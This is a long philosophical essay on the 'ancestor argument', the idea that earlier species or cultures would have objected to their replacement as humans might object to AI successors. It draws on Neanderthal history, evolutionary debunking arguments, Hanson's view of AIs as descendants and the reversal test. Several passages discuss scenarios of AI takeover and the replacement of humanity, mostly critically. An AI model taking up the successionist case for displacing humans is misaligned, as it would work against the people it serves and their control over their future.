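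In 2018, Judith Beier and colleagues compared skulls and found similar rates of head injury in Neanderthals and in *Homo sapiens* of the following millennia. A few wounds over thousands of years are very weak evidence of a conflict between species. Even a proven battle would show only that two groups fought, perhaps over a cave or a herd, not that either cared about the future of its species.

There is one faint genetic hint of reluctance. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues list a bias in choosing mates among the possible reasons why late Neanderthals had no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors. But they list several others, including that mixed children may have fared worse, and either group could have had the bias.

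### Why selection does not produce loyalty to a species

Evolutionary theory gives little reason to expect that Neanderthals cared about their species. If a gene made one of them risk his life to keep *Homo sapiens* out of Europe, and he succeeded, every Neanderthal would benefit, including those who lacked the gene and took no risk. They would leave more children on average than he did, so the gene would become rarer. Selection between species could in principle favour species whose members took such risks, but species die out far too seldom for this to outweigh the selection that happens within them every generation.

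Helping relatives is different, because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping tends to spread when

*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2 and for first cousins 1/8. Giving up one child of one's own therefore pays only if it gives a sibling more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight. For a random member of the same population *r* is about zero, because it measures how much likelier than average two individuals are to share a gene. No benefit to such a stranger is then large enough.

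Biologists explained much animal behaviour as being for the good of the species until George Williams persuaded most of them to stop in 1966. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the previous males' cubs, which doesn't benefit the species but lets the new males father their own cubs sooner.

Humans make sacrifices for people who are not close relatives. The economist Samuel Bowles has argued that war between bands could have favoured those who risked their lives for their own band. His theory is disputed, and even if it is right, it explains loyalty to a band rather than to the species, because neighbouring bands nearly always belonged to the same species.

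Selection can also favour a preference for mates of one's own kind if mixed children do badly. The Max Planck researchers think many Neanderthal genes were harmful to *Homo sapiens*, since selection quickly removed them from large parts of the genome. Some wariness of Neanderthal mates might therefore have been useful. But that wariness can't have been very strong, given that the interbreeding went on for about 7,000 years.

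A Neanderthal band would presumably have fought anyone, Neanderthal or not, who threatened its children or food. The loyalty some people now feel to humanity as a whole is more likely to be learned, or an extension of their feelings about family and group, than an adaptation for protecting the species.

### How the successors portrayed them

Neanderthals left no account of themselves, so everything people believe about their character comes from our species, which replaced them. William King, the geologist who named *Homo neanderthalensis* in 1864, doubted that its thoughts had ever risen above those of a brute. Two years later, the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel proposed calling it *Homo stupidus*.

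The French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule did more lasting damage when, between 1911 and 1913, he described a skeleton from La Chapelle-aux-Saints as a stooping creature with bent knees and a head that jutted forward. Boule's expectations probably contributed more to the mistake than the old man's arthritis, which Live Science blames. Erik Trinkaus re-examined the bones in 1985 and concluded that the disease did not explain the stoop. In 1957 William Straus and Alexander Cave had already suggested that a Neanderthal who was washed, shaved and dressed in modern clothes would attract little notice on the New York subway.

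National Geographic's *The last days of the Neanderthals* reproduces a series of faces painted for London's Natural History Museum in 1951, running from an australopithecine through a Neanderthal to an early *Homo sapiens*. Scientists at the time tended to see *Homo sapiens* as the peak of evolution, a view that makes it easy to think nothing much was lost when Neanderthals vanished.

Researchers now view Neanderthals far more favourably. Neanderthals made sophisticated tools and wore ornaments of feathers and shells. They probably buried some of their dead and had some form of language. In *Neandertal Demise* (2014), the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed claims that Neanderthals died out because they were inferior in weapons, diet, use of symbols and other respects, and found that the archaeological record did not support these claims.

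In *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror* (Popular Archeology, 2026), the historian Peter Sahlins argues that people have used Neanderthals as a mirror, first portraying them as brutes who made *Homo sapiens* look superior and later as kin "just like 'us'". He compares the old story of clever invaders conquering primitive natives to a colonial fable. The newer portrait rests on much better evidence than Boule's, but Sahlins is right to be a little suspicious of it, since it still rates Neanderthals by how closely they resemble their successors.

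In his novel *The Inheritors* (1955), William Golding tried to imagine how Neanderthals experienced being replaced by modern humans. The book opens with a passage from H. G. Wells suggesting that Neanderthals may have inspired the ogres of folklore. Golding tells most of the story from the point of view of Lok, a gentle Neanderthal who thinks in pictures and has trouble connecting them. When one of the newcomers shoots an arrow at him, he doesn't understand that it is an attack. The newcomers carry off two children from his group, and soon most of the others are dead. Lok fears the newcomers but is also fascinated by them. In the last chapter Golding switches to the point of view of the newcomers, who are also terrified and believe they are fleeing from devils.

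Golding made his Neanderthals too innocent. They eat meat only when another animal has made the kill, whereas real Neanderthals hunted large game. But his guess about their motives is good. Lok and his companion Fa follow the strangers because they want the children back. They never try to save their species, and probably don't know they belong to one.

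## The argument that earlier species would have objected too

Golding's Neanderthals never learn that their species is ending. The ancestor argument is about what they would have thought if they had known, and it has three premises.

1. An earlier species able to understand its own replacement would have rejected it.
2. That replacement was not bad.
3. Humanity's situation is similar in the ways that matter.

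If all three are true, the earlier species' reaction would have been a false alarm in a case like ours, so the human reaction is weak evidence that replacing humans would be bad.

Butler made an early version of the argument in 1872, but few writers since have spelled it out. It often comes up as a question. *Is AI risk assessment too anthropocentric?*, a newcomer's post on LessWrong, asks whether apes should have let humans evolve if they could have decided. The newcomer doesn't know, since apes would probably be better off without people.

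The clearest published version of this argument uses human cultures instead of species. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a forum post against pausing AI, describes a hypothetical tribe of hunter-gatherers to whom "the development of agriculture would feel like an existential risk". The post accepts that the tribe would have been right in an important sense, because war, slavery and population replacement wiped out whole forager cultures, but argues that the world was larger than the tribe and continued without it. The writer expects that people will one day find it just as narrow to equate the end of humanity with the end of the world, and is glad that earlier people gave up their world for material progress.

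The biologist Michael Levin makes a related argument in *The Space Of Possible Minds*. He writes that a species that fails to change dies out, and one that changes is no longer the same species. He therefore asks people who or what they are willing to be replaced by, and thinks that only a fearful and unimaginative species would answer "nothing". This is a good reply to anyone who wants humans to stay as they are for the next million years, but a weaker one to someone who expects change and wants their own descendants to be the ones who change.

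### Whether earlier species would have objected

When one species slowly turns into another, no generation has reason to object. The Marginalian (2014) describes Richard Dawkins's point, from a children's book, that if you follow your family tree back 185 million generations you reach a fish, yet there was never a first human.

The first premise therefore has to be that *Homo erectus* would have objected if somebody had explained what its lineage would eventually become. But a *Homo erectus* able to understand that explanation would hardly be *Homo erectus* any more. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom points out that chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand what being human is like, including human ambitions and philosophies. He suspects that humans are similarly unable to understand what being a radically enhanced successor would be like.

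People who try to guess how an earlier species would have reacted to being replaced mostly imagine themselves in its place, so they come up with a human reaction. This is a problem because the argument is supposed to provide past examples of mistaken objections. If a species left no record of its opinions, its objection is imaginary, and people have based it on the same human feeling whose reliability is in doubt.

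Hunter-gatherers are a better example because they have fully human minds and some of them have known farmers as neighbours. The anthropologist Richard Lee reported in the 1960s that a !Kung man in the Kalahari saw no reason to plant crops when the world had so many mongongo nuts. That is a real opinion about farming, though it sounds more like a preference for an easy life than horror at the end of his way of life. But farmers are human too, so the version of the argument with the most believable first premise is also the least like replacement by AI.

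### Hanson on rivals and descendants

Robin Hanson claimed in July 2026 that evolved beings are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants. If he is right, an ancestor shown its distant descendants should have felt indulgent, however strange they looked. The first premise would then be true only of species that lost out to a rival, as the Neanderthals largely did. And since Hanson counts AIs as descendants, he has to say that people who recoil from them are making a mistake that most of their ancestors would not have made about their own descendants. His claim is more of an alternative to the ancestor argument than a defence of it.

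Hanson gave his reasons at greater length in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), which called the urge to fight AIs "a huge evolutionary mistake". He thinks that for at least ten thousand years culture has shaped people's behaviour more than DNA has. Engineers are now giving AIs human traits such as humour, friendship and a liking for liberty, and those AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they build.

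Hanson compares fear of AI with a proposal to keep everyone on Earth. Space is big, so people who settled there would eventually outnumber those who stayed behind, and might kill them. He thinks it would be silly to ban space travel for that reason. While nobody lives in space, there aren't yet two sides to choose between, and both groups would be descendants of people alive today.

In his 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts some odd consequences of his wide definition of a descendant. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are your descendants, though poor ones, because they share few of your features and soon stop rolling. A novel has descendants if it leads other people to write similar novels. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most, need the most support, do the least harm to other descendants and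 are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will probably do well by these standards.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memes (ideas and habits that spread by copying), argues that Hanson's definition of "descendant" is far too wide because it muddles separate lines of inheritance. AIs inherit from human memes but not from human DNA. The post says that, by Hanson's definition, even the gut bacteria a person excretes would be descendants. It also argues that people who object to AI are not making an evolutionary mistake, because they belong to a DNA lineage and have noticed a competitor.

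Hanson can stick to his definition, since he says he is using a technical term. But then his readers' other objection, that the definition gives nobody a reason to care, is harder to answer. His appeal to natural selection doesn't help, because the fact that selection favours something doesn't give people a reason to value it. Selection also favours male lions that kill other males' cubs.

The comparison with space also fails if human and AI descendants come into conflict. Parents who love all their children still take sides when one attacks another. If AIs were going to displace people's grandchildren, an indulgent ancestor would have to choose between them, and Hanson's own list includes harm to other descendants as a point against the AIs. His argument works for AIs that leave humans alone, but many of his opponents are worried about AIs that would harm or displace them.

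### The winners as judges

The second premise, that the earlier replacement was not bad, seems obvious to most people. But everyone who finds it obvious belongs to the species that won. Any successor with some self-regard will approve of its own arrival, whether or not the arrival was a good thing. The likelihood ratio for its approval is

P(successor approves | replacement was not bad) ÷ P(successor approves | replacement was bad),

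and this is close to 1 for the same reason that the ratio for the predecessor's protest is. Someone who ignores the protest because any species would have made it should ignore the approval too. That includes the forum writer's gladness about farming.

An essay in Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, imagines that the Neanderthals had won. Only about 10,000 of them were alive at any one time, roughly one for every 800,000 people alive today. Neighbouring groups probably lived well over 100 kilometres apart. Neanderthals also seem to have been warier of strangers than we are, and according to the essay, it is hard to imagine them building cities. If their descendants had taken up moral philosophy, they might have counted peace and quiet among the greatest goods and been thankful that our noisy, crowded species had died out.

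The sample of past replacements is also biased. Only a successor that can think about the past can review it, so a replacement that ended in mindlessness would never appear in anyone's list of precedents. Hanson makes a related point in his essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, excerpted in a post by Arjun Panickssery (2023). Describing the fear that endless change may take civilization somewhere bad, he observes that people have benefited from change so far, "but maybe we just got lucky".

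One way around the problem is to ask how those who were replaced fared, and the answer varies. If Neanderthal numbers fell as slowly as the longest estimates of their overlap with modern humans allow, most individuals may have lived much as their grandparents had. Many foragers fared worse, a point conceded in the forum post itself. *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* adds that farming opened up possibilities that hunter-gatherers would have endorsed less by their own values. The apes in the newcomer's question are our cousins rather than our ancestors, but humans have taken much of their forest, and every living species of non-human great ape is now endangered.

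Whether the ancestors' objection would have been mistaken depends on what they feared. A forager who feared that the world would be worth less without her people may well have been wrong. If she feared that farmers would take her land and end her way of life, she was right, even if someone twelve thousand years later enjoys living in a city. People who object to AI successors today have both kinds of fear, and the ancestor argument counts, at best, against only the first.

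*Alignment and succession* treats the second kind as sufficient. It holds that people and their lineage should be allowed to go on living and holding power even if somebody "proved" that something else was "more optimal". A reader asked why the founders of AI companies shouldn't be equally unmoved by the post's own arguments, and why AIs shouldn't claim the whole reachable universe on the same grounds. These are fair questions, and the claim clearly needs limits, but a limited right is enough for the forager to object when someone takes her valley.

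### Differences between the past cases and this one

The third premise is that humanity's situation resembles the earlier ones. It plainly differs in one respect, because AIs and humans have no common ancestors. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had common ancestors a little over half a million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Both raised slow-growing children in small groups, and both probably grieved for their dead, so much of what a Neanderthal loved survived in some form among the newcomers. Hanson is right that AIs inherit something from humans, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But engineers can train a trait out of an AI in a way that nobody could have trained parental love out of *Homo sapiens*.

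We also know that *Homo sapiens* is conscious, because we are *Homo sapiens*, so conscious experience continued after the Neanderthals disappeared. Nobody can yet be sure that it would continue if AI replaced us. David Brin (2026), a science fiction writer, reports that after three days with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Dawkins suggested that such machines may be conscious. Levin is sympathetic to unfamiliar minds, but in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* he considers it premature to say where any given AI belongs, because no one has a good definition of the inner perspective that people think they have and machines lack. This is probably the most serious difference between the two cases, because replacement by AI could have the worst result a peaceful replacement can have, an intelligent world with nobody there to enjoy it, which was impossible when *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals.

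*Homo sapiens* had also managed without help for a couple of hundred thousand years before the last Neanderthals died. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* illustrates why this matters with improved ants called Ants 2.0. They are as clever as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests, leave trails to food, sting predators or look after their young. If they replaced ordinary ants, they would quickly die out, leaving no ants of either kind. The essay's concern is that AI could likewise be clever enough to destroy humanity but lack some trait it needs to flourish afterwards.

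The example is a little unfair to AI, since a pigeon can't study ant biology and a superintelligence could. But the essay also points out that an AI would have to want the missing traits, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it would.

Another difference is that people are building their possible successors on purpose, whereas nobody decided that farming should replace foraging or that the Neanderthals should die out. Even if an accident turned out well, that does not make it right to cause a similar event deliberately. Humans have reason to be glad that the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs made room for large mammals, but few people would say that a dinosaur able to steer the asteroid should have directed it at Earth.

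Finally, people can think about AI before it takes over. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* describes two future countries run by AIs, where humans contribute nothing to the economy. One country devotes itself to giving its humans every pleasure. The other spends less on its humans and more on resources and technology, so it gradually becomes stronger. It might then conquer the first and later dispense with its own humans too. Whether or not this forecast is right, it is an argument about competition that anyone can check. The ancestor argument doesn't apply to objections like this, because they rest on more than instinctive aversion.

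But thinking ahead has limits. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants could once have aligned humans with ant interests. They could have asked for sugar and for people to watch where they step, but they would have had no concepts for most of what humans went on to do. He expects human concepts to fit a superintelligence's options about as awkwardly. Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself, and thinks present ethical views will eventually stop applying at all.

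If they are right, people should put less trust in their own judgments about very strange futures. Hoel takes this as a reason to keep the future human. But as Rubin's example of the frightened lemur shows, the same doubt applies equally to favourable and unfavourable judgments, so it doesn't make humanity's case more like those of earlier species.

These differences make the third premise very weak as a claim about outcomes. The fact that the replacement of the Neanderthals went tolerably well is almost no evidence of how the replacement of humans by AI would go. The premise is stronger as a claim about the reaction itself, since a person today may well feel what any threatened creature feels.

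### A Neanderthal, a peasant and a crueller successor

If a Neanderthal woman in France 45,000 years ago were told her people's future, her reaction would depend on which part she heard. If she learned that they would dwindle over the next hundred generations, with each band losing about one person per generation, she might shrug, as most people do about the death of the sun. If she learned that strangers would take over the valley where her children find food, she would want to fight them. If she learned that billions of people would one day carry a little of her people's DNA, she might be pleased, or it might mean nothing to her. And if someone described a modern city, with 800,000 people for every Neanderthal, she might well be appalled.

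Only the last of these reactions looks much like a mistake, and even that is uncertain, because she would be judging the city by a Neanderthal's tastes just as people who love cities judge them by human tastes. Her anger about the valley would be justified. So the best-known example of the ancestor argument gives little support to the first premise, which requires her to object to replacement itself.

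It is easier to imagine a medieval peasant objecting to the future than an earlier species doing so. Hanson argues in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* that if people had really understood what changes were coming, most would probably have voted against most of them, and he credits progress partly to their ignorance. In forty years of talking about the future, he has found audiences vaguely optimistic until someone shows them plausible details, which make them deeply uncomfortable. This is hard to reconcile with his view that evolved beings indulge their descendants, since the peasants' descendants made the modern world. Perhaps the indulgence lasts only while the ancestors can't see very far ahead.

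Suppose a peasant from the England of 1300 could see England today. In his village, roughly a third to a half of children die before they grow up. In today's England nearly all of them live, and nobody starves in a bad spring. He would surely think this wonderful, but it is not obvious whether he would vote for such a future. He would also find many churches almost empty and hardly anyone praying for the dead, and he might conclude that his descendants were going to hell.

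The predecessor's reaction is useful because it is mixed. He agrees with modern people about the survival of children, and does so by a standard he already held, so his agreement is much better evidence of improvement than modern people's satisfaction with themselves. They disagree about religion, and modern people can't settle the matter by reporting that they don't miss it. An observer who knew only which parts of the future pleased him and which appalled him would learn something about whether the change was good, which counts against the idea that a predecessor's opinion is always worthless.

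The peasant's case is limited because his successors are human. One of Hanson's readers raised this objection to the original post, commenting that "all humans die" seems an important difference between AI takeover and ordinary cultural change. If the peasant had learned that the last human would die in 1900, he would have found it much easier to decide how to vote.

Humanity's successors might be conscious, brilliant and cruel, and keep weaker animals alive because they enjoy hurting them. Their historians could dismiss humans' objections to being replaced by saying that Neanderthals would have objected too, that every species imagines its own end to be a catastrophe, and that things turned out very well. They would be using the ancestor argument exactly as people use it now, yet the replacement would have been terrible. So the argument can't distinguish a good successor from a monstrous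 one. Some people would say that humans are already close to this example. Humans kill more than 70 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after miserable lives on factory farms. If animal suffering counts for much, it isn't even clear that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was good.

People can object to a cruel successor because it is cruel, whatever they feel about being replaced. Scott Alexander appears to judge successors this way, since he writes in Astral Codex Ten that he can imagine stories about them that would put him on either side of the argument between Page and Musk.

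If the ancestor argument is right, people's rejection of a replacement is only weak evidence that it would be bad. Suppose someone thinks, on other grounds, that a certain replacement has a 60% chance of being bad, and that humans would reject it with a probability of 95% if it were bad and 90% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so learning that people reject it raises the 60% to about 61%. Any past false alarms are a reason to think people would be very likely to reject a replacement that isn't bad, but not a reason to lower the 60%.

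Someone convinced by the ancestor argument should stop citing the bare reaction against being replaced as evidence, since it would arise against any successor. But that is no reason to accept a particular successor, which they should still judge on what they have reason to believe about whether it feels anything, how it treats others and how it means to take over. The thought that posterity will be glad should not comfort them either, because it relies on the opinion of those who gained from the replacement.

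## Whether the origin of the reaction discredits it

The ancestor argument is meant to show that people would reject even a good successor. Another way to cast doubt on that rejection is to examine its origin. If people recoil from successors because of evolution, upbringing or a dislike of change, their reaction may have nothing to do with whether replacement would be bad. But many sound beliefs also come from evolution or upbringing, so such an origin discredits a reaction only under certain conditions.

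### When a reaction counts as evidence

A reaction is a reliable guide if people have it much more often when something is bad than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures the difference, and multiplying by it updates the odds that a replacement would be bad:

odds after learning of the rejection = odds before × [P(rejection | bad) ÷ P(rejection | not bad)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people agree there is a 95% chance that humans would reject a bad replacement. The first thinks there is a 90% chance that humans would reject a harmless one, as in the earlier example, so her ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.06. The second puts that chance at 30%, so his ratio is about 3.2. Both then learn that humans do reject a particular replacement.

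| Chance that it is bad, before | After, with 95% against 90% | After, with 95% against 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 44% |
| 50% | 51% | 76% |
| 80% | 81% | 93% |

The first person's estimate barely changes, whatever it was at first, while the second person's can go from even odds to about three in four. They disagree only about how often humans would reject a replacement that wasn't bad, which nobody has measured. If the reaction were purely reflexive, the ratio would be close to 1. The surveys on extinction give some reason to think it is less reflexive than that, since people changed their answers when researchers described a better future, but those surveys did not include a successor.

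Even if a reaction is nearly reflexive, its absence can be informative. By the first person's numbers, humans would accept a bad replacement 5% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If they accepted one, she should halve the odds that it was bad, which lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. So someone who thinks people reject successors automatically should pay close attention when people accept one.

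Counting how many people share the reaction would also be a mistake. If a hundred people reacted independently and all of them rejected a replacement, even the likelihood ratio of 1.06 would multiply to more than 200. But if they all react from the same cause, the hundredth rejection adds almost nothing to the first. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) quotes a passage in which Derek Parfit made a similar point about attitudes to time. People prefer a pain in the past to a smaller one in the future, and evolution explains why. Parfit argued that since everyone would have this attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1. He added that the attitude might still be justified on other grounds.

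All this assumes that whether a replacement is bad doesn't depend on how people react to it. If it is bad partly because it frustrates people's wish for humanity to continue, then their rejection is a sign of that wish and, almost by definition, good evidence that the replacement is bad. Doubts about the reaction's reliability are therefore most serious for someone who treats the aversion as a clue to impartial value.

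### What a debunking argument needs

A debunking argument goes further than Parfit did, to the conclusion that a belief is unjustified because of its cause. Kahane formulates it with two premises.

1. The causal premise: someone holds a belief because of a certain process.
2. The epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.

If both are true, the belief is unjustified. Kahane's simplest example is a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. A more familiar one is a doting mother who admires what her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

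A debunking argument addresses only whether a person is entitled to a belief. A belief produced by an unreliable process can still be true. So even a successful debunking of the aversion to replacement would not show that replacement is harmless or give anyone a reason to welcome it.

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have used this form of argument against common intuitions about killing. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. Greene suggests that people evolved to recoil from close-range violence, which is ancient, but not from killing someone by flipping a switch. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other wasn't.

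Such an argument works only if the suspect cause leaves no room for a better one. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this doesn't discredit relativity. Likewise, a person's first recoil from AI may have led them to look for reasons, and those reasons may be good. Someone who objects to a violent takeover because it would kill people has a good reason, whatever first made them uneasy.

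Debunking is most useful when a person has no further reasons to give and is left with only an intuition. In this debate, that happens in the case of the peaceful fading-out, where nobody suffers, everyone consents and the successors flourish. If a person still feels that something terrible has happened but can't say what, the cause of the feeling matters a great deal.

It is doubtful that evolution explains the aversion to being replaced. Kahane thinks evolutionary debunking requires at least a strong innate disposition. But selection rarely favours loyalty to a species, and children put humans first much less than adults do, so people may learn much of the aversion. A debunker can answer that the aversion is an accidental by-product of evolved feelings about family and strangers. By Kahane's reasoning, this would discredit the aversion further, because an accident has less connection with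 moral truth than an adaptation does.

The debunker can also appeal to history instead of evolution. Singer, for example, suggests that people oppose euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years. The epistemic premise is harder to defend here, since people learn good reasons as well as prejudices from their culture.

### How far the doubt spreads

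If evolution discredits the aversion to being replaced, it may discredit many other values too. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has influenced nearly everything people value. Almost everyone thinks they have a reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures that thought the opposite would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like social insects, Street suggests, they might have valued their own survival only as far as it was useful to the community. Such people might willingly give way to a more useful successor.

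Street argues against the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, which she calls realism and Kahane calls objectivism. Defenders of this view have to explain how natural selection relates to those independent truths about value. If the two are unrelated, values shaped by selection could match the truths only by luck, just as someone who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer could arrive only by luck. Thinking harder doesn't obviously help, because people can test a value only against their other values, which selection has also influenced.

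The alternative claim is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive what was truly valuable. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who feel they must protect their children leave more descendants whether or not the feeling is true, so its truth isn't needed to explain why selection favoured it.

Street's solution is to give up objectivism. *Darwin and moral realism* instead defends objectivism. The paper supposes first that a normative claim is true, then that it is false, and argues that in either case objectivists can accept one side of the dilemma, so evolution gives them no new reason for doubt. If this defence works, it protects people's attachment to humanity as well as their other values.

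Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that an evolutionary explanation undermines the case for favouring oneself or one's family but not the case for universal benevolence, since selection is unlikely to have produced equal concern for everyone. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, replies that if their argument against partiality succeeds, they must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad, and if they can defend that conviction, the argument fails. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* also calls their position unstable, because whatever protects their view would protect the common-sense morality they attack.

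In his earlier paper, Kahane imagines a man who longs to count the blades of grass in his backyard. Somebody tells him that his backyard is nothing special, and that if he counts grass at all, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting it impartially is pointless too. In the same way, if evolution discredits people's concern for their own children, extending that concern to all sentient beings doesn't repair it.

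Evolutionary debunking could also undermine successionists' own arguments. Derek Shiller's case for replacement depends on the premise that happier lives are better and that this gives people a reason to bring them about. Kahane thinks the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad is among the most obvious candidates for such debunking, since animals that liked food and sex and hated injury had more young.

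The belief that more intelligence is better is at least as open to doubt because of its origin. Humans live by their wits and have long done well by choosing clever allies and mates, so it's not surprising that they rank minds by cleverness. A species that survived by its sense of smell might admire a successor that could smell better. Successionists who appeal to intelligence or happiness therefore rely on intuitions whose origins are at least as suspect as those of the aversion they dismiss.

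They could answer that people know directly that pain is bad, because anyone who has burned a hand has felt it. This is a good answer, but it supports much less than Shiller needs. Knowing that a burn is bad for the person who has it isn't enough to know that a planet of happy machines is better than one of somewhat less happy humans.

Debunking also requires objectivism, since a process can fail to track moral truth only if there is an independent truth to track. Sigal Samuel can reject the argument because she thinks that all value is value to someone. Successionists use the argument, but most of them believe that value is the same whoever is judging, which leaves their own moral views more vulnerable to it than Samuel's.

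### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test to detect bias without tracing its origins. They were defending the use of genetic engineering to make people more intelligent, and they suspected that many opponents simply preferred things as they were. The test has four steps.

1. Someone thinks that raising a certain quantity would have bad consequences overall.
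2. Ask them whether lowering it would be bad as well.
3. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it, and they should explain why.
4. If they have no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The third step rests on the fact that most quantities can take many values and only a few of those can be peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the world were already at one. Sometimes there is a good explanation, though. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. Americans can reasonably keep feet and pounds because switching to metres and kilograms would cost so much. Bostrom and Ord also consider the risk that a change might go badly, and the view that people have no duty to create better-off people in place of others. They don't think any of these four explanations succeeds as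 an argument against higher intelligence.

On risk, Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, so Bostrom and Ord take uncertainty about the results as a point in favour of the change. This resembles the ancestor argument and has the same weakness, because the people praising the results are products of the change.

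They also devised a stronger version, the double reversal test. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Scientists develop a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage, and nearly everyone would accept it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before it arrived. Nobody would pour more poison into the water to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had used the therapy with no poison in the water, so anyone who would let it happen has a strong reason to favour the therapy even without the poison.

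Replacement doesn't fit the simple test very well. The obvious quantity to test is the share of important decisions that humans make, which is already close to 100%, so there is no point in asking whether it should go up. Someone who values human control can consistently want as much of it as possible, and a preference for the top of a scale is not the kind of coincidence that Bostrom and Ord had in mind.

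The test works better on transformation. People who want human nature to stay exactly as it is presumably don't want to become more like *Homo erectus* either, so they should explain why human nature happens to be best as it is now. But Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. A successor as far beyond humans as humans are beyond lemurs would be a very large change.

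The double version of the test can be adapted to human control. Suppose an epidemic clouded people's judgement for fifty years, and conscious machines took over enough of government to keep it running as well as before. When the epidemic ended, people could take those decisions back, or leave the machines in place and be governed better than ever. Many would want the machines to step down, as a regent does when the king comes of age. These people pass the test, which suggests that they care about who decides as well as how well things go. Anyone who would keep the machines, but would have opposed bringing them in before the epidemic, has reason to suspect that their opposition was status quo bias.

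Whether someone passes the reversal test matters less if it is sometimes reasonable to prefer what exists. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave each student either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be irrational. But they think an ethical judgement should do more than reflect what the judge is fond of.

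Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a bias towards existing things of value can be fully rational. Nebel's opening example is Coca-Cola's 1985 decision to replace its classic drink with New Coke. Tasters had preferred New Coke in blind tests, but customers were furious, and the company brought the old drink back within three months. Clarke (2016) contends that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

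People seem to owe some loyalty to what they already have, as G. A. Cohen believed. A man who won't trade his old dog for a healthier and cleverer one is not making a mistake. But other people can't learn anything about the new dog from his loyalty. If the aversion to replacement is a form of loyalty, it can be reasonable without being evidence that the successor's world would be worse than ours.

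### Kass on repugnance

Bostrom and Ord complain that the US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to human lifespans and then dropped the subject. The council worried about much longer lives, but it did not want shorter ones and denied that the present length was ideal. Its chairman was Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who had given the best-known defence of trusting one's aversions.

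Kass published *The Wisdom of Repugnance* in The New Republic in June 1997, a few months after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep. He opposed cloning people and thought the widespread revulsion at it was worth heeding. In crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which can't be fully explained by reasoning. He asked whether anyone could adequately justify the horror at father-daughter incest or at eating human flesh, and whether being unable to do so would make the horror suspect. He granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them.

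Kass's critics have many examples of misguided disgust. After Edward Jenner described vaccination in 1798, opponents were revolted by the idea of putting matter from a diseased cow into a child, and a cartoonist drew patients with small cows bursting out of their arms and faces. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, compared with 94% in 2021. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that societies regularly direct disgust at people they want to keep down, including Jews, gay men and members of low castes. Kass's own disapproval of licking ice-cream cones in the street has also weakened his case.

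Examples alone can't settle how reliable repugnance is, since each side picks its own. Kass's examples also support him less than they seem to. Incest between father and daughter almost always involves an abuse of power, so people can condemn it without relying on repugnance. To test whether repugnance can reveal wrongs that reasoning misses, we would need cases where people were right to feel it but found the reasons only later.

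The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tested whether people would still condemn an act when the usual reasons against it were removed. He told them about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many still called it wrong but couldn't say why. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants didn't believe that the siblings came to no harm. People who recoil from the idea of humanity peacefully fading out may likewise be responding partly to what would probably happen if anyone tried it, even though they have read that everybody consents and the machines are happy.

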